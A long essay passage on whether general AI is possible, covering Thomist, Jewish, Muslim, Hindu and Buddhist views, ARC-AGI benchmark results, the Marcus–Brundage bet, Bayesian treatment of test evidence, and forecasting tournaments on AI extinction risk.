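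Aquinas nevertheless argued that the intellect itself is not bodily. Someone who understands what a triangle is understands something true of all triangles, but any triangle in matter is one particular triangle. The philosopher James Ross gave a modern version of the argument in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), which runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person adds, she follows one definite rule, which covers every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever consider.
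2. What a physical device does always fits more than one rule. If nobody ever enters a number with more than a thousand digits, a calculator's whole working life fits the rule "add". It fits equally well the rule "add, unless a number has more than a thousand digits, and then answer 5".
3. So adding is not a wholly physical process.
4. Whatever a computer does is a wholly physical process.
5. So a computer does not add, though it produces the same marks as someone who does.

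A critic can reply that engineers could inspect the circuits to see what the calculator would do with longer numbers. Ross thinks this doesn't help, because real circuits break down and run out of room, so what they would do also fits many rules. A critic can also attack the first premise. Ross took the example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who used it to raise the same doubt about people, who have also done only a limited number of sums. Ross answers that if people never followed definite rules, nobody would ever have reasoned validly, including the person raising the doubt.

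Even if Ross is right, his argument sets no limit on what computers can achieve. It applies even to a pocket calculator, which by his account "does not add" but still gives correct totals. Like Searle's Chinese room, it concerns whether a machine that gives the right answers is thinking.

Thomists also answer Turing's elephant, arguing that an elephant with a rational soul would be a new kind of animal, and a machine with one would no longer be a mere machine. Al-Ghazali, the eleventh-century Muslim theologian, made a similar point in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*. He wrote that God cannot create knowledge in a lifeless object, because "lifeless" means without awareness, and an object that became aware would no longer be lifeless. Both answers are only about what people should call an artefact that came to think, so they neither limit God's power nor rule out such an artefact.

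### The image of God

According to Genesis, God created human beings in his own image, but the text doesn't say what the likeness is. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld's *In Our Image* (2002) distinguishes three main readings. The image may be the task of ruling the rest of creation on God's behalf, a capacity for relationship with God and other people, or a property such as reason.

Thinking machines threaten the belief that humans are made in God's image only if that image is the ability to reason. WORLD's *It's not human*, an opinion piece in an American evangelical magazine, presents the most pressing challenge of AI as one to "the uniqueness and dignity of human beings as reasoning creatures". If the image is instead a task given to humans, a machine that did the task better would still not have been given it. If the image is relationship, reasoning ability is irrelevant. Camosy, a speaker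 at a panel described by the Catholic University of America, said that people "are not primarily 'thinking things'" but creatures made to love and be loved.

The Vatican gives a further reason for not basing human worth on ability, which is that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a frail old person may be unable to do much but still have their full dignity. This shows that a person can have dignity without the usual abilities, but not that something with all those abilities would lack it. To conclude that, a believer must also hold that dignity comes only from being created in God's image and that no machine will ever be created in that image.

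Protestants disagree about whether redemption could extend to machines. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor in Florida, said in 2015 that Christ's redemption extends to all of creation, "even AI". *AI Does Not Pose A Challenge To Christianity* quotes him and argues that a machine has no life or free will, cannot sin, and so needs no redemption. It also claims that the Bible never anticipates non-human intelligence. But angels appear throughout the Bible, and Christians who believe in them already accept that an intelligent being need not be human. Aquinas wrote at length about how angels know things without having bodies.

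### Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist views

The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, contains a story about an artificial man whom Rava created and sent to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira spoke to him, got no answer and told him to return to his dust. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi ruled that such a being, later known as a golem, could not count among the ten men required for public prayer, partly because counting it would imply that Rabbi Zeira had committed murder. The ruling concerns the golem's standing, not whether making one is permitted or possible. Because Rabbi Zeira gave his order only after the man failed to reply, some later readers may conclude that a golem that could talk would have deserved different treatment, and others that its artificial origin justified the same treatment either way.

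According to the Qur'an, the spirit is God's affair and people have received little knowledge of it. A Muslim could take this as a reason to deny that engineers can create a spirit, and also as a warning against being too confident about where God will place one.

Samkhya, one of the classical schools of Hindu philosophy, holds that intellect, the sense of self and the ordinary mind are products of matter. Consciousness is separate from them and only witnesses what they do. A follower of Samkhya should therefore find a reasoning machine unremarkable, but would ask whether any consciousness was witnessing its reasoning.

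Most Buddhists deny that there is a permanent soul, so they cannot object to AI on the grounds that machines lack one. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a record of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama declined to rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. Other Buddhists hold that a moment of consciousness can arise only from an earlier one, so they would deny that computation alone could start a stream of consciousness. This objection concerns whether machines can be conscious and has little bearing on how capable they can be.

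### Official statements

The Vatican's Note says that AI often matches or surpasses people in speed and skill, and that it can propose solutions its programmers did not foresee. It defines AGI as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, and does not claim that such a system is impossible. But it denies that performing tasks amounts to thinking. It says that human intelligence belongs to the whole person and includes love, moral judgement and openness to truth.

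Some passages are harder to classify. The Vatican says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which suggests that it might one day. But it also says that AI's confinement to a logical-mathematical framework imposes "inherent" limits. "Replicate" is ambiguous too. It could mean giving the advice that a wise person would give, which a panel of judges could assess by comparing the two, or having a conscience, which they could not assess that way. The Vatican is clearer about empathy, saying that AI can simulate empathetic responses but cannot feel empathy.

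Catholics can treat parts of the Note as open to discussion. According to *AI and the Vatican*, earlier notes from the same department often aimed to correct doctrinal errors or reaffirm truths of faith, but this one did not.

Pope Leo XIV, elected in 2025, has continued in this direction. In a June 2025 message, he wrote that wisdom has more to do with recognising the meaning of life "than with the availability of data" (Leo XIV, 2025). At UNESCO in September 2026, he said that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means, and warned against judging people by their efficiency, according to Stanciuc's *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (2026). On 30 October he addressed a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes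 him as saying that "machines are tools, not persons". His argument against legal personhood for AI, that it might obscure human responsibility and leave victims of harm facing "a faceless entity", does not depend on believing in souls.

The *Evangelical Statement of Principles* on AI, which the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission published in 2019, separates ability from personhood even more plainly. Its signatories expect AI to "far surpass many human abilities" but deny that it will ever have the worth of those who bear God's image. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, issued in 2020 by the Pontifical Academy for Life and several partners, asks for transparency, accountability and similar safeguards. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and Buddhist and Hindu leaders in 2024. Leaders of different faiths could sign it because it doesn't require them to agree about what a mind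 is.

Individual writers often go further. *What place does AI have in ministry or the lay apostolate?*, in Catholic World Report, says that AI has no soul, and therefore no intellect or will, and that it "cannot and never will" understand, feel or advise. People already get advice from AI every day in the ordinary sense, so "advise" must mean more here than saying useful things. *AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines* (2026), in the same publication, relies on a secular argument that goes back to Hubert Dreyfus. Experts have tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and cannot fully put into words, and the argument goes that AI can't acquire it. This is a prediction about skill, so a sufficiently skilled machine could disprove it without challenging anyone's religious beliefs.

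### Sammons and the dribbler

Eric Sammons is the clearest example of someone who accepts evidence of AI's abilities but still denies that AGI is coming. In *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming* (2026), an article in the Catholic *Crisis Magazine*, he grants that an AI disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. Mathematicians had failed to settle it for almost a century. He also says AI helped him repair his car from a few photographs. But he thinks the experts who expect AGI soon are all wrong, because they don't know what intelligence is.

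Sammons compares AI to the world's best dribbler of a basketball, whom no professional team would want because he cannot shoot, pass, defend or even run with the ball. On this view, AI's mathematical results don't bear on whether general AI is coming, because Sammons would expect AI to excel in its narrow speciality either way. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so he is consistent in not changing his mind.

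But his own examples, refuting a conjecture about polynomials and finding a fault in a car, have little in common, so a system that could do both would have more than one skill, unlike a player who can only dribble. To keep the comparison, Sammons needs to specify which abilities correspond to shooting and passing before a machine acquires them. He suggests one area when he links the experts' mistake to their social awkwardness. If AI lacks the ability to deal with people, researchers can test it on that ability.

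Sammons also shifts his definition of AGI. He first says that it could do any cognitive task an educated human can do, then in the next sentence requires it to match the smartest human in every field, a standard nobody has ever met. Both versions define AGI by tasks. A Catholic reader might agree with Sammons because intelligence in the full sense includes love and openness to God, which no theorem could show a machine to have. That may be true, and it is a reason to deny that a system deserves the name "AGI", but not a reason to doubt that one will soon do the tasks.

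### What surveys measure

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how much of a role, if any, AI should play in various areas of life. For "advising people about their faith in God", 73 per cent said none at all. The figure covers religious and non-religious people together. The question was also about what AI should do rather than what it can do, so some of those who said "none" may think a chatbot could explain the Sermon on the Mount perfectly well but still want a priest to do it.

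Religious belief doesn't always make people warier of machines. In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported eight experiments with about 2,500 participants. Those prompted to think about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters such as films, food and investments. Karataş and Cutright suggest this is because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes. But people can trust a recommendation without believing that the adviser thinks, so the study doesn't show how faith affects belief in general AI. Researchers could investigate this by asking the same people about their religion, about whether machines could one day do particular tasks, and separately about whether a machine that did them would have a mind.

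### Faith as a hinge

Pritchard applies his theory of hinge commitments to religion and calls the result quasi-fideism. Fideists hold that faith neither needs nor admits rational support. Pritchard says this only of a believer's most basic religious convictions, which he regards as hinges. The believer's other religious beliefs can have reasons for and against them. He adds that secular people have no advantage here, because everyone's reasoning rests on commitments that nobody has justified.

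Jeroen de Ridder argues in *Against Quasi-Fideism* (2019) that the theory's central claims are either implausible or have unattractive consequences. One difficulty is that people do lose their faith, sometimes after years of thinking about suffering or reading history, while hardly anyone comes to doubt that they have hands. Pritchard can answer that hinges change when the beliefs around them change. The parity also seems too generous. If a conviction only needs to be basic to someone's outlook, a committed believer in astrology could claim the same standing for the influence of Mars.

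Even if these objections succeed, Pritchard's quasi-fideism still allows some rational argument about AI. Clara's conviction that God gave her a soul may be a hinge, but reasons can count against her belief that a simulated brain would babble, because that belief is not a hinge.

### Arguments Clara could accept

Ines might begin with the AI assistant she uses at work. Clara is certain that it has no soul, but she can see that it drafts contracts and answers questions sensibly. Her own beliefs therefore imply that these tasks don't require a soul, so she no longer has a reason to expect that a simulated brain would babble because it lacked one. The argument uses her doctrine as a premise, and to accept it she has to give up only an opinion about what the soul does.

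Clara may suspect a trap, because each ability that machines gain seems to leave the soul with less to do. Ines is in a poor position to reassure her, but a Thomist priest could. He might explain that, in the Church's teaching, the soul is what makes the whole person alive, rather than a hidden part that does the reasoning instead of the brain, so a machine that reasons well takes nothing away from it. Clara would hear this as a better account of her own faith rather than a concession to Ines. Rival readings of the image of God can help in the same way, because a Christian can stop identifying that image with reason, identify it with relationship instead, and still accept Genesis.

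Arguments like these can persuade Clara that a machine could have the abilities general AI requires, but they give her no reason to accept that a machine could be a person. Ines would need to decide whether that matters to her. An employer planning for automation doesn't need to settle whether a machine could be a person, but a court considering legal rights for machines might.

### Physicalism under the same test

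The argument that general AI is possible relies on the premise that brains are physical systems, and many of its supporters also hold the wider view that everything is physical. Religious believers who reject this wider view share that position with many philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and about 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism.

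Neurons firing without a physical cause would count against physicalism, but a determined physicalist could respond by predicting that physicists would discover a new force. The philosopher Carl Hempel saw a related problem with defining "physical." If the word means whatever today's physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because today's physics is incomplete. If it means whatever a finished physics would describe, nobody knows what physicalism excludes. Physicalism still has more support than some religious doctrines, because the search for physical causes in the brain has a long record of success. But some physicalists treat their view as a framework commitment, so it shouldn't surprise them if a neuroscience textbook doesn't change Clara's mind.

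Religious critics can be just as selective. Zeale quotes Snell, a Catholic analyst, who says that physicalist accounts of intelligence are failing more than AI itself is. If AI's weaknesses are evidence against those accounts, its successes must be some evidence for them, and critics who cite only the weaknesses have decided the answer in advance.

### Is belief in general AI a religion?

Sceptics often compare belief in AGI itself to religion. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) writes that attending an AGI conference as a sceptic resembles "attending a church service for someone else's faith", and describes the field as having a "faith in scaling laws", the observed trends by which larger models perform better. Hanna and Bender mention that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, led chants about AGI. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design,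 calls AGI a "religious ideology" in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* and compares its believers to sects that keep predicting a new order. He says his critique is philosophical and scientific, and that he uses religious terms only to illuminate it.

This description is partly fair. People in any movement may chant, defer to leaders and treat doubters as outsiders, and Salvaggio reports that colleagues in AI policy apologise before saying anything sceptical. But a group's behaviour is weak evidence about whether its beliefs are true. If astronomers chanted at every eclipse, their predictions would be just as accurate. Clara could also fairly ask why "religious" should be an insult.

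The charge has more force if it means that believers in AGI ignore contrary evidence. Scaling laws are a poor example, because they are measured regularities, and a large model that fell well short of the trend would count against them. Salvaggio also wrote in 2025 that apparent improvements were often tricks of presentation, but that does not explain the refutation of a mathematical conjecture, which even Sammons accepts. The charge fits forecasts better. Sammons recalls that Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2026. A forecast that names a year can be refuted, unless "AGI" is defined so loosely that the forecaster can declare success whatever happens.

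Claims that general AI is inevitable deserve the most suspicion, because the fact that it is possible does not mean that anyone must build it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present godlike machines as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make them safe. The first of Leo XIV's five considerations was that the future of AI "is not pre-determined", and someone who is sure that general AI is possible can agree with him.

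## What AI progress can and cannot settle

Since the 1950s, people on both sides of the dispute over general AI have made forecasts that named a task or a year and turned out wrong. Few gave up their wider view as a result.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Hubert Dreyfus mocked such forecasts in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, where he observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965. But he also thought that a strong player sees at a glance which part of the board matters, and that a program counting through possible moves had no substitute for this. In May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion,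 Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have described human players correctly, but counting through moves turned out to be a good enough substitute for their way of seeing the board.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. In February 1996, after it had won one game of a match against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He gave up the assumption that chess at that level takes general intelligence, but did not conclude that Deep Blue could think.

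### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI, a test meant to be impossible for a machine to pass by such a shortcut. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers should be of little use. Two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest that Chollet's non-profit runs. During the 2024 contest the best score by a program rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent (ARC Prize, 2024). Several models now score 98.5 per cent.

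A harder version followed in 2025, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent on it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited this score, along with slow progress on other problems that people find easy, as strong evidence against general AI in the very near future. But by December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent (ARC Prize, 2025), and ARC Prize's *Results* list 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. A group of 400 people who took the test averaged 66 per cent, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*.

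ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch, which the test's creators took to show how far AI was from human adaptability.

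Since then scores have depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize runs the test in two ways. In the standard set-up, every model has the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted set-up, the model uses its developer's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table gives scores on hidden games, taken from ARC Prize and, for the standard set-up from October onwards, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

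| System | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | about 80% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

People naturally remember their thoughts from one move to the next, which is a reason to prefer the adapted set-up. But ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

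ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that AI would go on needing many more actions than people, even when it solved a game. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected, and he brought forward his forecast for general AI.

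### The Marcus and Brundage wager

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately without spoilers.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
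3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books of Pulitzer quality.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality.
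9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel quality.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks. The AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human help. Developers may adapt a system to a task within reason, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Each task should require only modest resources, about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, are excluded. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

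In a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI passes, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it doesn't. These odds favour Brundage only if the probability that AI will pass is above 20,000/22,000, or about 0.91. Marcus could accept them while thinking that AI would probably pass, so they are weak evidence of how likely he thinks that is. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

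The judges have not yet ruled. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. But the judges will apply a slightly different test, because Marcus and Brundage agreed that a task should count if AI could do it at modest cost, even if no one had yet made it do so.

Some recent results bear on particular tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence about learning new games, although its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the proofs task requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. The judges would have to decide whether a proof is a scientific discovery and whether Alpöge's part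 was small enough.

The result will be more informative if Brundage wins, because both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus could win even if AI were generally intelligent by the standard of Chen and colleagues, who compare it with an individual human. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten tasks would stretch the most proficient humans. A system that did the other six would still need to do two of those four, and very few people could do even one.

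### Legitimate and empty repairs

A broad view about AI is not enough to predict a test result. To get from "today's machines lack general intelligence" to "they will fail this test", a sceptic must also assume that passing requires general intelligence, that the questions were new to the machine, and that the testers ran the test properly. Philosophers of science call these auxiliary assumptions. If the machine passes, the sceptic can consistently keep the broad view by giving up at least one of them. Hofstadter gave up the assumption that chess requires general intelligence. Others attribute a pass to brute force or to contamination, meaning that the questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Optimists can likewise blame the test when a machine fails.

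In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote that such repairs are normal in science and proposed a way to judge them. A repair is progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. A series of repairs is degenerating if it only explains away each failure after it happens.

Astronomy has examples of each outcome. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where to look. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable because it gave astronomers something specific to look for, but believing in it became less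 reasonable after decades of failed searches.

Hofstadter's revised view, that chess takes no general intelligence, does well by this standard. It implies that a machine could be the best in the world at chess and useless at everything else, as Deep Blue was.

The charge of contamination is often justified. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have documented it across widely used tests. If contamination explains the scores, they should fall on questions nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. ARC Prize tests commercial models on hidden tasks and requires developers not to keep them, though it admits that a few may leak. It keeps a more closely guarded set for its contest, in which programs run without internet access. On 4 December 2026 it announced that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had scored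 91.25 per cent on that set for ARC-AGI-2, so leaked questions cannot explain why machines now pass it. A sceptic can still say that developers practised on thousands of similar puzzles. If that practice explains the scores, they should fall sharply on a different type of test. ARC Prize plans to launch one in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The charge is harder to sustain for games a system learns as it plays. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game's rules and keep the results in files. They scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games.

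Brute force explained Deep Blue's success, but on ARC-AGI-3 it would produce many wasted actions, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people. A sceptic could point instead to the cost of computing. Test runs of Astra's best-scoring versions cost roughly $19,000 to $26,000, while ARC Prize paid human players about $13 for each game they tried. That difference is real, but it concerns how cheaply machines learn, not whether they can. A sceptic who thinks the cost will stay high could predict how high it will be by a given date.

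Marcus welcomed Astra's results as a vindication because the model had recorded the games in a compact symbolic shorthand, and he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But if "symbolic" covers any notes that a language model writes to itself, hardly any success could count against his view. He could make the claim easier to test by predicting that a model prevented from using such shorthand would do much worse on new games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) does make predictions that can be checked against later results. He expects "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where answers can be verified.

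Critics often accuse sceptics of changing their standard whenever a machine meets it. ARC Prize did not do this when it said that Astra's near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because it had said when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not be proof.

Optimists have also answered poor results with explanations that held up when tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to a set-up that did not retain its reasoning. If this was right, models should do much better when they keep it. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent without retained reasoning and 99.9 per cent with it. The prediction held, though the model achieved the higher score with the help of its developer's memory software.

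Forecasts of imminent general AI have a worse record. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. His reason was that the computing hardware for AI was growing at least tenfold every year. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, without explaining why the hardware had not been enough or what this implied about the next few years. The new forecast is more specific about what AI will do, but Marcus says that Musk has simply moved the date back, and that he ignored both of Marcus's offers to bet a million dollars on the outcome.

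AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August and counted one as a success, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failed forecasts included Musk's for 2025 and the claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site grades only the most publicized predictions, so one in five is probably not typical of forecasters. Researchers have also erred in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before.

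### Ana and Ben

Repairs also affect how much a result should change someone's credence. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.9 that general AI is achievable, and Ben has a credence of 0.05. They then learn of three results, each with a probability of 0.9 if general AI is achievable and 0.15 if it is not, which gives each result a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.15 = 6. If the results are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216.

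Ana's odds rise from 9:1 to 1,944:1, a credence of about 0.999. Ben's rise from 1:19 to 216:19, a credence of about 0.92. The gap between their credences shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.08, although they have persuaded each other only about the strength of the results.

Now suppose Ben thinks the tests were contaminated, so he puts the probability that machines would do well on each test at about 0.82 even if general AI were not achievable. Each likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.82, or about 1.1, and the three multiply to about 1.33. Ben's odds become 1.33 to 19, a probability of about 0.07, which leaves him further from Ana than when they started.

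Their quarrel has moved from whether general AI is achievable to how likely the results would be if it were not. Ben's figure of 0.82 implies something about what was in the training data, and an auditor could look. Suppose he is only half sure that all three tests were contaminated, and thinks this equally likely whether or not general AI is achievable. The chance of all three results if it is not achievable is then

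0.5 × 0.82³ + 0.5 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.28

against 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 if it is, and his credence rises only to about 0.12. If an audit reduces his suspicion to 0.02, the same three results take him to about 0.73. The audit does far more to move Ben than another high score on a test he distrusts. It matters that contamination would affect all three tests together, because that is why Ben can't treat them as independent.

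Some disagreements of this kind are not about anything an auditor can check. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about when general AI will arrive. Some of them may disagree about likelihoods that nobody yet knows how to estimate, such as how likely a system without general ability is to do well on open-ended work. Asking them to put numbers on these likelihoods still gives them something more specific to argue about.

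If Ben's credence is exactly zero, no evidence can move him, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Someone with a proof may feel entitled to a credence of zero, but only if they are certain that every premise is true and every step is valid. With a credence of one in a million, Ben would still be a severe sceptic, but ten results as strong as these three would raise his credence above 0.98.

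### What no result can settle

Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. A single machine that did would refute them, but no number of failures could prove them right, because someone might succeed later. For the same reason, no delay could refute the claim that people will build general AI some day, though one success would prove it. Adding a date, as Marcus and Brundage did in their bet, makes either claim testable but also much weaker. If Brundage loses, AI might still be able to do the tasks by 2040.

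Failures can still count as evidence if someone has estimated how likely success was. Suppose Ana, starting again from her original credence of 0.9, thinks there is a 0.8 chance that somebody will build general AI by 2050 if it is achievable. If nobody does, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, because failure had a 0.2 chance if general AI is achievable and was certain if it is not. Her credence should then fall to about 0.64. If she never gives such an estimate, even a century without general AI need not lower her credence.

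Test results cannot settle a claim that is compatible with any performance. Huang announced that AGI had arrived without saying what he meant, so no failure could count against his claim. Searle's thesis that programs do not understand is also compatible with any performance, as is Walter's claim about the machine on the dairy farm. For Walter, the likelihood ratio of any performance is 1, so even if every score in the table reached 100 per cent and he applied Bayes' rule correctly each time, he would remain exactly as sure that nothing in the machine understands.

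## Disagreement about the dangers of AI

People who agree that general AI is coming can still disagree about whether it will kill them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has twice brought such people together to try to persuade one another.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about events a few months or years away. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, so participants had a reason to try to change each other's minds.

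AI experts and superforecasters mostly failed to agree about the danger of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The experts were also more pessimistic about the other risks, but by a smaller margin.

Some readers blamed the tournament itself for the continued disagreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, the views of better-informed people with more time should have moved closer together.

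### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the results in 2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. The eleven risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and argued their case well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

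Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. For eight weeks they read, wrote their reasons on a private forum and talked in pairs on video calls. The sceptics also read essays arguing for concern and questioned experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

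The median forecast among sceptics rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12, while among concerned participants it fell from 25 per cent to 20. The discussions caused little of this fall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because AI risk had begun to get attention from governments and the public that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the result. At the end, the participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and their lists for their opponents closely matched the opponents' own. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Both knew that the concerned group pointed to rapid progress, the lack of any known way to make advanced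 AI pursue the goals people intend, and commercial pressure on companies to be careless. The participants may still not have taken the opposing arguments seriously, since people can summarise an argument without doing so.

Opponents in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said it had shifted beliefs, 24 per cent said it had not, and about 41 per cent said the matter was complicated. Those scholars could run studies together to test their claims, which isn't possible for claims about the year 2100.

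### What would change their minds

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which the institute defined as questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the moderators produced about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into precise questions about future events. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From these figures, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how likely each participant would consider a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

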